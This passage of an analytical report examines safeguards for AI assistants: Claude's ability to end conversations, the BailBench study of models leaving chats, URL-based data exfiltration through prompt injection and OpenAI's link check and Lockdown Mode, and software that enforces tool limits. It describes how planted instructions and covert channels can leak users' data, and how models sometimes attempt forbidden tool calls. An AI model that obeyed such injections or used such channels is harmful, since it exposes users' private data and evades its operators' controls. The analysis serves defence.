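If *p* is 30%, the limit has a 70% chance of lasting one year, a 49% chance of lasting two and about a 34% chance of lasting three. For a 90% chance of lasting three years, the annual risk would have to be about 3.5%.

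The 30% is illustrative, but ChatGPT's history allows a crude comparison. The four limits in the table lasted about 22, 28, 42 and 16 months before OpenAI loosened them. A fifth, approval for purchases, had lasted about 22 months by December 2026 and was still in place. The five limits were in force for a combined total of nearly 11 years, and four were loosened, which corresponds to about a 31% chance per year that a given limit is loosened.

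The close match is partly luck. All five limits come from one company, and four of them stand out because they changed. Including more limits that held, such as Atlas's ban on running code, would lower the estimate. The years are also not independent. A competitor's launch can push the company to relax several limits in the same month, and an incident such as the Hugging Face attack can make it less likely to relax any of them for a while.

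The formula also ignores the possibility that a loosened limit will be restored. If the chance of that is 10% each year, the chance that the limit is in force after three years rises from 34% to 41%, and over the long run it is in force a quarter of the time. But restoring a limit does not undo what happened while it was loose, so 34% is still the right figure for a harm that needs to happen only once.

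These odds affect how long safety evidence stays useful. Suppose an operator watches 30,000 conversations with a search-only assistant and sees no serious harm. If those conversations are representative and independent, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 10,000. That bound applies to the model together with the tools it had. If the operator then adds a booking tool, the 30,000 conversations put no bound on the rate of harmful bookings, because the model couldn't make bookings in any of them.

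Some of the evidence still applies if the model itself has not changed, including tests of whether it gives dangerous advice or follows instructions hidden in a page. Testing what it does with a payment tool requires a payment tool, but the tool can be fake. An operator that expects to add bookings next year can connect a fake booking service now, let the model read planted reviews, and count how often it tries to reserve the wrong hotel. A capable model may notice that the service is fake and behave better than it would with a real one, so a good result is less informative than a bad one.

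The operator can also record which tools and permissions each safety test assumes, and treat the result as expired when any of them changes. For ChatGPT, a test from March 2023 would have needed repeating when the model became able to submit forms, and again when its code could reach the network, when it began to look for tasks on its own, and when it could sign in by itself. OpenAI also replaced the underlying model several times over those years, and each replacement would have needed new tests even if the tools had stayed the same.

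## Claude's ability to end conversations (2025)

While OpenAI was giving ChatGPT more ways to act, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 an action that only closes a chat. It introduced the feature on 15 August 2025 in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*. Claude was not a search-only assistant, but such an assistant has this same action alongside search. The action could help with containment if models used it reliably when something went wrong.

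### What the feature does

The feature works only in Anthropic's consumer chat apps. The tool, named "end_conversation", blocks new messages in that chat. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, list the conditions that Opus 4 received with the tool:

- The model may use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user.
- It must never use it when there may be a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, or when the user may be in a mental health crisis.
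- It must give the user an explicit warning first.
- If the user asks it to end the chat, the user must confirm that they understand this is permanent.

The user loses very little when Claude ends a conversation. They can start a new chat immediately, and their other chats stay open. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Someone who abused Claude after an hour of planning a trip could go back to the message before the abuse and keep all the planning. Anthropic allowed editing so that people would not lose important long conversations, but it also lets a persistent attacker try again with most of the conversation intact.

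### Why Anthropic added it

Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly out of concern for model welfare, since a model might have interests that matter morally. The company was highly uncertain whether Claude has any such interests, and described the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

Two pieces of research before the release suggested a reason for the feature. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' testing, describes a search through 250,000 conversations between users and an early version of Opus 4. An automated screen found signs of distress in 1,382 of them, or 0.55%. Repeated requests for harmful or graphic content were the most common cause, though some cases followed the model's failures at technical tasks. Anthropic did not claim that these signs reflected real feelings.

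For the other test, Anthropic created 850 simulated users in 18 categories, each played by a Claude model. Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. The researchers counted how often it did so before the seventh turn, because that was when two copies of Opus 4 ended conversations with each other on average. It most often ended chats that involved harmful content, privacy violations or sexual requests, and least often ordinary ones about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts.

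In one sample conversation, the model ended the chat in its second reply, after the simulated user had insulted it twice. This was much sooner than the released feature's rules allow. The test shows that Opus 4 could distinguish abusive users from ordinary ones, but real people may be harder to classify than simulated users because they can be rude and still need help.

### Which later models have it

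Anthropic has not given the feature to every later model. Its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, says only that "some Claude models" can end chats with abusive users.

Anthropic changed the instructions for later models several times. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic told Opus 4.5 in November 2025 that it could insist on kindness when insulted, which a model can do without a tool. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, could end a chat with an abusive user after one warning. Willison noticed that Anthropic dropped this guidance from the instructions for its successor, Fable 5.1.

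Fable 5.1 may still have the tool, because Anthropic publishes these instructions without the descriptions of the model's tools. Opus 4.7 probably lacks it. When Willison asked the model to list its tools, its alphabetical list had nothing between "create_file" and "fetch_sports_data", where this tool would appear. However, a model's account of its own tools is weak evidence, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) tells the model that its visible list is incomplete. The same instructions tell it to stay steady and maintain self-respect if a user becomes abusive, with no mention of ending the chat.

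### Who controls the stop

Ending a conversation helps most when the user is the source of the problem. A user who wants dangerous instructions may keep rephrasing a request or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Closing the chat interrupts this. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, suggested that the feature could make jailbreaking harder. It probably does, but only slightly, because an attacker can easily start again. The model may also keep talking. When a reporter tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude would not end the conversation.

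The ability to end conversations may also keep some long ones from becoming strange. When Anthropic let two copies of Opus 4 talk freely for 30 turns, they tended to drift into spiritual poetry, strings of emojis and silence. When the copies could leave, they usually did so before that happened. This is encouraging, given Microsoft's trouble with long Bing Chat sessions, but the conversations were friendly, so the result doesn't show whether a model would leave if that meant giving up a harmful aim.

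A misbehaving model is a harder case. For its own stop to work, the model has to notice that something is wrong and then use the tool:

*P*(stop) = *P*(notices) × *P*(uses the tool, given that it notices)

If a planted review has misled the assistant into recommending the wrong Lisbon hotel, it is unlikely to notice the problem, because the answer looks like a good one. If the model is deliberately deceiving the family, it may notice every time, but the probability that it ends the conversation could be close to zero. The option to end the conversation does not restrain a model that has no reason to use it.

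A stop imposed from outside the model avoids this problem because the model does not decide whether to use it. Microsoft's limit on the number of turns per session ended Bing Chat conversations whether the model had been helpful or hostile.

| Who controls the stop | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model | When the model notices a problem and ends the chat | The fault that causes the harm can also prevent the stop |
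| The user | When the user closes the chat | The user may trust a harmful answer |
| A fixed rule, such as a turn cap | When the chat reaches the limit | Harm can occur before the limit, and useful chats end too |
| The operator | When a filter or a reviewer detects a problem | Detection can fail or come too late |

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to prevent the company from stopping or pausing it. This instruction matters for an agent that could interfere with its own controls. A search-only assistant has no tool for reopening a closed chat, so the operator can stop it even if it ignores the instruction. Users can stop it less reliably, because it can still persuade them to keep talking.

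Some systems combine outside detection with the model's own judgement. According to the Opus 4.7 instructions, Anthropic may send the model a warning when a classifier detects a possible problem. The model then decides how to respond, so a misbehaving model could ignore the warning. If the software closed the chat when the classifier fired, ending it would no longer depend on the model, but false alarms would disrupt users more.

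### How often models leave

Ensign and colleagues measured how often models leave when they have the option, which the paper calls "bailing". One of the researchers, Kyle Fish, works at Anthropic. They offered the choice in three ways:

1. *A tool.* The model could call a function to switch to a new conversation.
2. *A phrase.* The model could write a particular word to do the same thing.
3. *A question.* After each reply, the software asked the model whether it wanted to continue or leave, then removed the question from the conversation.

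To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, the researchers tested three smaller models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B) on real ChatGPT conversations from the public collections WildChat and ShareGPT. Each model wrote its own response to every user message, and the researchers counted the conversations that it left at least once.

The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The higher figures are misleading, partly because models left more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, which may have inflated the rates by up to four times. Also, 22% of Qwen's apparent exits under the question method were mistakes. In one case, after a user had been asking for translations, the model treated the question about leaving as another text to translate. After adjusting for both problems, the researchers estimated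 a range of 0.06% to 7%.

They also built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories, and tested many more models on it. Each model answered every message ten times per method. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models released for anyone to run. At Anthropic's median rate, a model would leave about 36 of the 1,630 conversations, even though 1,460 of the messages involved harmful requests.

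A model can refuse a request without leaving, so the low rates do not mean the models complied with the rest. Anthropic's rules also require Claude to try redirection before it leaves. BailBench omits persistent requests and abusive users, the cases for which Anthropic designed its feature. The low rates are therefore little evidence of how often Claude would leave after ten abusive messages. They do show that an operator cannot assume a model will leave whenever it receives a harmful request.

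Jailbreaks are a more relevant test because they weaken the model's usual defence. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B by placing a jailbreak and a compliant reply before each BailBench message. The models refused less often but tended to leave more often. They left without refusing in an estimated 34% of cases at most, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak. Leaving can therefore provide some protection when refusal fails, but it is far from sufficient. If a jailbreak removed every refusal and the model left 34% of the time, 66% of the requests would still get through.

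A model may end a conversation too late to prevent harm. Under the question method, the software asked whether the model wanted to leave only after the model had answered, so ending the chat could not take back any dangerous instructions in that answer.

The wording of the choice also affected the results. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, which left unusually often, ended 59% of conversations on 59 neutral prompts when the question listed leaving first, but only 11% when it listed staying first. A safety measure this sensitive to the order of two options would be hard to rely on, although most models were less erratic.

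The models also could not actually leave in these experiments. The researchers told them that their choice would not affect the current conversation, so the rates might differ if leaving had consequences. Qwen2.5-7B did not always account for this. In one case it called the tool 13 times without effect, then wrote the story the user had requested. Even a stop that the model controls works only if the software closes the chat on the first valid call.

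The study measured how models respond to users. Its main gap is that it did not measure whether models stop their own misbehaviour. The closest evidence is that Qwen sometimes left the conversation after a user correctly pointed out its error, and explained that leaving would prevent the user from relying on more false information. This suggests that a model may stop when it recognises a fault, though such explanations can be unreliable. It provides no evidence that a model would stop while it was trying to deceive someone.

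### When leaving causes harm

Ending the conversation after a correction also has a drawback, as it would have in Bing Chat's *Avatar* dispute. If the Lisbon family points out the six steps at the door and the assistant closes the chat, it cannot help them find a hotel with a ramp. A model could also end conversations to avoid questions about its mistakes.

Ending a conversation with someone in distress is much more serious. Some models in the study left the conversation when users raised mental health concerns, wrote in capital letters or described writer's block. Qwen wrote that it found the emotional subject difficult. Even if a model cannot give a person all the help they need, closing the chat could leave them feeling rejected at a dangerous moment.

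Staying in a conversation can also protect other people. When the researchers wrote a message from someone who had planted a bomb in a crowded building and wanted help covering it up, the model refused to help but did not end the conversation. The researchers' explanation was that staying gave the model a chance to talk the user out of causing harm. Anthropic's exception for users who might harm themselves or others is sensible for the same reason.

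However, the exception depends on the model recognising the risk and following its instructions. An operator could add an outside check by disabling the ending tool whenever a classifier detects signs of a crisis. It could also have the software enforce the warning, so that the model's first attempt to end the chat only displays a message and lets the user reply. That would help if a planted web page contained instructions to end the chat, or if the model had mistaken an angry correction for abuse.

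Anthropic's other safeguards limit the damage when Claude ends a conversation by mistake. The user can still edit an old message or open a new chat, and editing matters more to someone who had a long and useful conversation. A person in crisis may not try either, so the rule against ending conversations with them is still necessary.

Ensign and colleagues suggest making the end of a conversation less final. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user temporarily, with permanent blocks for severe abuse. A short pause might calm an argument, but Auren's block covers all of the user's chats, so a mistaken block does more harm than Claude mistakenly ending one conversation. They also propose a gentler option, in which the model could decline to reply but leave the conversation open, then respond when the user changes the subject or calms down. This would still not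 restrain a misbehaving model, but it would let the user continue after an unjustified exit.

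## How ChatGPT stops data leaving through web requests (2026)

Whenever an assistant opens a live web page, it sends the requested address to the site, which commonly logs it. The address can therefore carry data out of the conversation, and ending the conversation cannot bring that data back.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the Lisbon family might not notice if a planted instruction made the model add their passport number to a web address. The request can happen in the background while the chat window loads an image or previews a link, so the answer they see may contain nothing sensitive.

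Images let a model contact a website without a browsing tool. The model includes an image's address in its reply, and the chat window fetches the image to display it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this weakness to OpenAI in early 2023, and to Microsoft because Bing Chat had it too. According to his Embrace The Red blog post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed the problem that May by blocking most images, and OpenAI added its first checks in December. Until Microsoft's fix, Bing Chat could do more than its list of tools suggested.

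Search queries can leak data to the owners of other websites, even when nobody is attacking. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT leaked private chats into Google Search (again)* describes a fault that put parts of users' prompts into search addresses. Google's systems picked these up and showed them to website owners in their analytics dashboards. The leak exposed no passwords. OpenAI said the fault had affected "a small set of searches" and was now fixed.

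*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that a user who approves a search tool also approves every address and query the model later sends with it, usually without seeing them. The user therefore cannot prevent data leaks by deciding whether to switch search on.

### How much a request can carry

The amount of data that can leak depends on how much of the request the model controls. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A message that can take *M* different forms carries at most log₂ *M* bits.

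Suppose the model can freely choose 100 characters of a web address from an alphabet of 64 symbols. Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, for a total of 600 bits. A 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, needs 16 × log₂ 10, or about 53 bits, so one request can carry eleven of them. A nine-digit passport number needs about 30 bits.

A model that can only choose among *N* fixed addresses conveys much less, because the choice it reveals to the site carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

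| What the model controls | Most it can convey per request | Fewest requests for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 free characters | 600 bits | 1 |
| A choice among 1,000,000 addresses | 20 bits | 3 |
| A choice among 1,000 addresses | 10 bits | 6 |
| A choice among 10 addresses | 3.3 bits | 16 |
| Which stored copy to read | Nothing reaches the site | Impossible by this route |

An attacker would often get less information than these upper limits. *N* counts only the addresses whose logs the attacker can read, so the attacker learns nothing from a choice between two newspapers unless they can read at least one newspaper's logs. But the timing and number of requests can convey a little extra.

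Limiting the number of requests also helps. When *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) was published, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt. The paper's method could therefore leak only ten characters per prompt, so a 16-digit number would have taken two prompts.

A low limit protects long secrets much better than short ones. It takes about 30 bits to give away the passport number, but only one to reveal whether someone in the family uses a wheelchair or whether a company plans to buy a competitor.

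### Lampson's confinement problem

This way of thinking about leaks is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem.

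He noted that when a program does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong results. A leak generally leaves no sign. Likewise, the family in Lisbon will discover the six steps at the hotel door but may never find out that a passport number left the chat.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could keep the data until its owner next uses it, save the data in the owner's files, or send the owner a message. Other leaks are harder to block. If the owner charges for the program, they must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the bill's form can reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also vary its load on the computer, so that another program can read a message in the slowdowns. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning a path that nobody intended for communication.

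A web address is like the bill in "A Note on the Confinement Problem", which the service's owner must receive even though it can leak data. The site needs the address to send the page, so the operator can only restrict what the address contains. The timing of the model's requests is closer to a covert channel.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical and proposed several less drastic rules:

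- The program must keep no memory from one use to the next.
- Any other program that it calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well.
- The customer, not the program, must determine everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels.
- If controlling the covert channels completely costs too much, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much they carry.

In a chat assistant, the second rule means that an outside search company must be trustworthy, since it receives the queries. The third rule allows an address that the user typed but not one that the model composed from private data. The last rule applies when the model chooses among fixed addresses, which leaks some information but much less than free text.

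Blocking the channels requires finding them first, but Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI decided that an allow-list of well-known sites was an insufficient defence, partly because many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. A request can start on a trusted site and finish on an attacker's, and checking only the first site would miss the redirect.

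People visit many sites beyond the most popular ones, so a strict list of reputable sites would also block many harmless pages, such as the website of a small Lisbon guesthouse. OpenAI worried that frequent false alarms would train people to click through warnings without reading them.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address and ignores the site's reputation. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the web automatically, records public addresses in an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
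2. ChatGPT tries to load an address automatically, either to read a page or to display an image.
3. The software looks for that exact address in the index.
4. If it finds a match, it loads the address without asking the user.
5. If it finds no match, it either tells the model to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation, and the user decides whether to open it.

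The check works because the crawler builds the index without access to the family's conversation, so an indexed address is unlikely to contain their passport number. Adding the number to the end of an indexed address produces a different address, which is almost certainly not in the index, so the match fails.

Anthropic uses a similar rule for Claude. According to Willison, Claude's page-reading tool opens only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. ChatGPT also seems to accept any address the user has typed into the conversation, according to Embrace The Red. Both designs come close to Lampson's third rule, because the model chooses from addresses it did not write.

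Exact matching is somewhat inconvenient on sites that create a new address for each search. A booking site might put the family's travel dates and number of guests into the address of its results page. A crawler is unlikely to have recorded that exact address, so ChatGPT would have to find another page or ask the family to approve the link. The warning would be accurate, since the address does contain details from the conversation, but the family would want to send them.

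### What can still get past the link check

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. The check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

Even the narrower claim has an exception, because the model can leak data by choosing which indexed addresses to open. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the technical paper that accompanies its post, according to Embrace The Red. The size of the leak depends on how many addresses an attacker controls in the index. Two are enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact, but revealing any possible 16-digit number in a single request would take ten quadrillion.

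Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should refuse to open the same address twice in a session, or keep a copy of the page for a few minutes and reuse it. Either measure would disrupt simple schemes that depend on repeated visits, but would barely change the theoretical limit on how much data a model could send. With 100 available addresses and ten requests, a model could convey at most about 66 bits, with or without repeats. Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order. If the attacker could not recover the order and the model could not repeat an address, the limit would drop to 44 bits, which is too few for a 16-digit number.

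The warning is weaker than the automatic part of the check because it relies on the user. According to OpenAI, the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble scams. An injection could lead the model to write that the family must open a link to confirm their room. They would still see the warning, but they would have a plausible reason to ignore it.

OpenAI also has to apply the check everywhere that ChatGPT can load an address, because a single unprotected image viewer would restore the 600-bit channel. Its earlier protections were missing from the Mac and iPhone apps, and Rehberger found ways around them elsewhere. OpenAI strengthened them around August 2025. Rehberger thinks the newer design is a significant improvement but warns that developers adding a feature may not know they need to use it.

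OpenAI's post explains the design but gives no figures for how often it stops an attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026), an outside study of prompt injection, reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT, while the model that developers use through OpenAI's API leaked in up to 100% of trials. If the 48 trials were independent and representative, the true leak rate in ChatGPT under those attacks was probably below about 6%. The study had no access to ChatGPT's internals, so it does not attribute the result to the link check. Different instructions, filters or model behaviour could also explain it.

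The same study shows why a check outside the model is valuable. The model leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials without a suitable confidentiality rule, in none when broadly instructed not to reveal it "in any form", and in 48.8% when the instruction named specific behaviours but omitted the broad phrase. Small changes in the instruction's wording therefore greatly affected the leak rate, whereas an address missing from the index fails to match however an attacker phrases the request.

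### Live and cached search

The link check limits what a request can reveal, but the site still receives the request. An operator can avoid contacting the site by letting the model read cached copies of pages that the operator already holds. The site's owner then cannot tell that anyone read the page, and reading it cannot trigger changes on a badly built site.

The cache must not fetch missing pages on demand. If it did, a model could request an address containing the passport number, and the cache would send that address to the attacker's site to fetch the page. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that ChatGPT cannot retrieve pages in this mode unless they are in the index or cache. This limit is inconvenient for users, but it prevents the leak.

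OpenAI and Amazon have chosen different defaults. For developers, OpenAI's *Web search* lists live search as the default, with cached and disabled as alternatives. If a developer leaves out the search tool, asking for a search in the prompt does not turn it on. AWS's *Web Search* explains that both searching and page reading on Amazon's cloud service use Amazon's stored copies by default, and that live access needs a separate permission.

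OpenAI also made cached search the default for Codex, its coding agent, in the ordinary modes that restrict what Codex can do on a computer. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that the default becomes live search when the user gives Codex full access. Full access therefore removes the limits on what Codex can do on the computer and, by default, also lets it read live pages, which are less controlled than cached ones.

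In June 2026, OpenAI added an "indexed" mode as a compromise between the other two modes. According to *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026), it sends live search queries but opens pages only at addresses that OpenAI's servers approve. Developers get fresher results than from a cache, and the model cannot write its own page addresses. But the query is still free text, so this mode protects private data only as well as the systems that handle the query do.

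Prompt injection is still possible with cached search, since a stored copy of the planted hotel review contains the same hidden instruction as the original. But caching makes attacks harder to adapt, because the attacker cannot change the page for a particular visitor or see that the visitor has read it.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, combines cached search with other restrictions. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for companies, schools and healthcare organisations, and extended it to personal accounts and small business plans in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside the company's network.

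The other restrictions follow the same principle. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

- ChatGPT cannot browse live pages or retrieve images from the web, and it may not display images in ordinary replies.
- Deep research, which produces long reports from many sources, is unavailable.
- Agent mode is unavailable too.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
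- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, though it can still work on files that the user uploads.

OpenAI removed or limited deep research and image display because they can send requests to outside systems. A rule that blocked actions and allowed reading would have kept both features, since they mainly help a user get information.

Connected apps are more complicated, because they can hold private data and send it elsewhere. On personal accounts and small business plans, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. Personal finance and shopping agent features are also unavailable. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions to allow, and Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn them all off.

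OpenAI advises those administrators against using untrusted apps at all. It also advises against letting a trusted app change something if an attacker might see the result. For example, ChatGPT could leak a password by adding it to a document that outsiders can read, even if a reputable service hosts the document. Using a trusted app only to read data is less risky, but the model may read the data an attacker wants to steal.

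People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from a menu. In a larger organisation, a workspace owner has to remove someone from the Lockdown role to restore a blocked capability. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT and then gives Codex full access still has an agent that can search the live web.

Willison (2026) praised Lockdown Mode because ordinary software enforces its limits, rather than an AI system deciding whether a request looks safe. He thinks cutting off the ways data can leave is the easiest way to prevent theft without making an assistant much less useful. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined attacker. The leaks that remain despite the link check support this conclusion, although the 48 failed attempts in *The Framing Gap* suggest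 that the default product is much harder to attack than an unprotected model.

### How close this comes to a search-only assistant

On a personal account, Lockdown Mode removes most of the tools that ChatGPT has and a search-only assistant lacks. It also restricts search more than an ordinary search-only assistant does, since the latter may contact live sites, but it leaves several other abilities in place.

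| Ability | Search-only assistant | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the user | Yes | Yes |
| Searching | Live or cached | Cached |
| Remembering earlier chats | No | Yes, if the user has memory on |
| Working on uploaded files | No | Yes |
| Generating images | No | Yes, where normally available |
| Using connected apps | No | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators decide in larger organisations |

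Memory is the most important difference. Lampson's first rule was that a confined program should store nothing between uses, but Lockdown Mode leaves ChatGPT's memory settings unchanged. For example, ChatGPT might save the family's travel details during a protected chat. If the family later turns Lockdown Mode off for one chat to check room prices, a model that can contact live websites may have access to those details. Turning memory off, or deleting the details first, would prevent this.

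OpenAI warns that instructions hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. It also does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents exfiltration, because data might leave through enabled apps, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques".

One such technique appeared within months. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode through a flaw in the ChatGPT application, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. This is an example of the difficulty Lampson described in listing every channel. A user's data can leave through another part of the application even if cached search works, so the flaw does not show that cached search failed.

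The protection makes ChatGPT less useful. OpenAI warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or out of date. The Lisbon family could learn from a cached page that a hotel has step-free rooms, but probably not whether one is available from 14 to 18 March or whether the lift broke yesterday. They could copy the current page into the chat themselves, along with any hidden text they happened to copy. If the assistant cannot find a page, it may answer from other information it has, so the family would need to know how old that information was.

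The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. The mode also cannot run alongside Developer Mode. At launch, OpenAI said it intended the setting for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considered it unnecessary for most others.

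That advice makes sense for someone asking about vacuum cleaners, whose conversation contains little worth stealing, but it is less convincing for a family that has pasted a passport number into a chat, even if none of them is prominent. The family could use Lockdown Mode while the confirmation is in the conversation, then look up live prices in a separate chat, with memory off, that contains only the dates and the need for a ramp.

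## Enforcing tool limits outside the model

Lockdown Mode enforces its limits with ordinary software, so they still hold when a planted page has misled the model. Many operators instead write their limits into the model's instructions, which affect how often the model asks for a forbidden tool but can't block the request.

Suppose a hotel company connects its assistant to a search tool and a cancellation tool, but wants only staff to cancel bookings. It could write "never cancel a booking for a guest" in the model's instructions, but the guest's messages and any pages the model has opened also affect its output. If the model still produces a valid cancellation request, the program that runs the tools cancels the booking. The company could instead make that program check each request against a list of tools allowed for guests and return an error for any other tool. Cancellation requests made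 for guests would then fail, however many the model produced.

Let *q* be the chance that the model attempts a forbidden call in a conversation, and *f* the chance that the software lets the call through. The chance of a forbidden action is

*q* × *f*

With instructions alone, *f* is 1. If the model attempts a forbidden action in one conversation out of 1,000, the operator can expect ten such actions in 10,000. A check that wrongly allows one in 100 of these calls would reduce the expected number to 0.1. But *f* can rise if a capable model looks for flaws in the check, because one flaw may let every later attempt through. Good instructions are therefore still useful.

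The software has to check what the agent is allowed to do, as well as whether it has logged in correctly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there. A hotel assistant that logs in as a manager can cancel anything the manager can, so it needs its own account with fewer permissions.

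### How much written instructions help

In *Contractual Skills*, Liu (2026) tested how much instructions reduce attempts to use forbidden tools. Liu had earlier developed GovernSpec, a format for describing an AI task as a contract that lists its permissions, prohibitions and points where a person must approve. The paper applies similar headings to skills, the instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work.

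Eight models received simulated tools in place of real customer-record, email, contract and code systems. Some tools could only read information, while others could also write, and Liu classed the latter as high-risk. The simulated users pressed for risky actions, and the general tool instructions did not identify the risky tools. Each model did 24 runs, divided among four conditions: no skill, a short skill, a long skill in ordinary prose, and a long skill in contract form. The table counts attempts to use high-risk tools, and the totals are sums of the rows.

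| Model | No skill | Short | Long, prose | Long, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Instructions of any kind made a large difference, but the contract form did no better than the short skill. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with either long skill than with none. But if Liu divided the runs evenly, each cell covers only six, so a few unusual runs could account for the differences between skills. Some models also avoided the risky tools partly by being cautious with the harmless ones, which made them less useful.

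Every high-risk call was blocked, but only because Liu had programmed those tools to always return "blocked". The experiment therefore measured how often models attempted these calls, and provides no evidence about how well a real check would block them. No model claimed to have completed a blocked action. Such a claim could lead a user to believe, for example, that an email had been sent.

Liu concludes that skills cannot replace controls on the tools themselves. Six attempts under the most detailed instructions support this, because each would have been a real action if the tools had worked.

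### RATION: limits on values and running totals

A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. An agent permitted to restart a computer service might read a planted log entry and restart the service repeatedly. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but together they keep the service offline. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, use this example to argue for limits on what an agent's actions add up to over a task. Most of them work at Perplexity, an AI search company.

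RATION combines a language model, which prepares the rules for each task, with ordinary software that enforces them:

1. Before the agent starts, the language model reads the user's request and extracts any stated limits, such as an email recipient or a maximum payment.
2. It matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. The category supplies a list of permitted tools and the usual amount of activity.
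3. The software intercepts every tool call before it runs.
4. If a call breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the list, the software blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke.
5. If a call would push activity above the usual level, the software holds it and asks the agent to reconsider.

Suppose the Lisbon family asks a booking assistant for one room from 14 to 18 March at no more than €600. RATION could check the dates and price of each booking and count the bookings. It would block a second €500 room, even though it is under the price limit. However, it would allow a single booking at the hotel with six steps at the door, unless the family had named the hotel they wanted.

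The usual level of activity covers total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, the limit for each is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. These limits are flexible, because the software raises a limit by half each time it intervenes. After *k* interventions, an initial limit *T* becomes

*T* × 1.5^*k*

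A limit of four changes therefore grows to six, then nine, and after five interventions it is about 7.6 times its original size. This avoids repeatedly interrupting an honest agent on an unusually long task, but it also lets a persistent hostile agent keep making changes. For containment, an operator should also set a fixed maximum for the limit.

The researchers compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of simulated tasks. The table shows two of these sets. DTap covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks devised by an automated attacker. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it learns more. "Tasks" means the share of user requests the agent completed while under attack.

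| Defence | DTap: attacks succeeding | DTap: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 65.7% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 58.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
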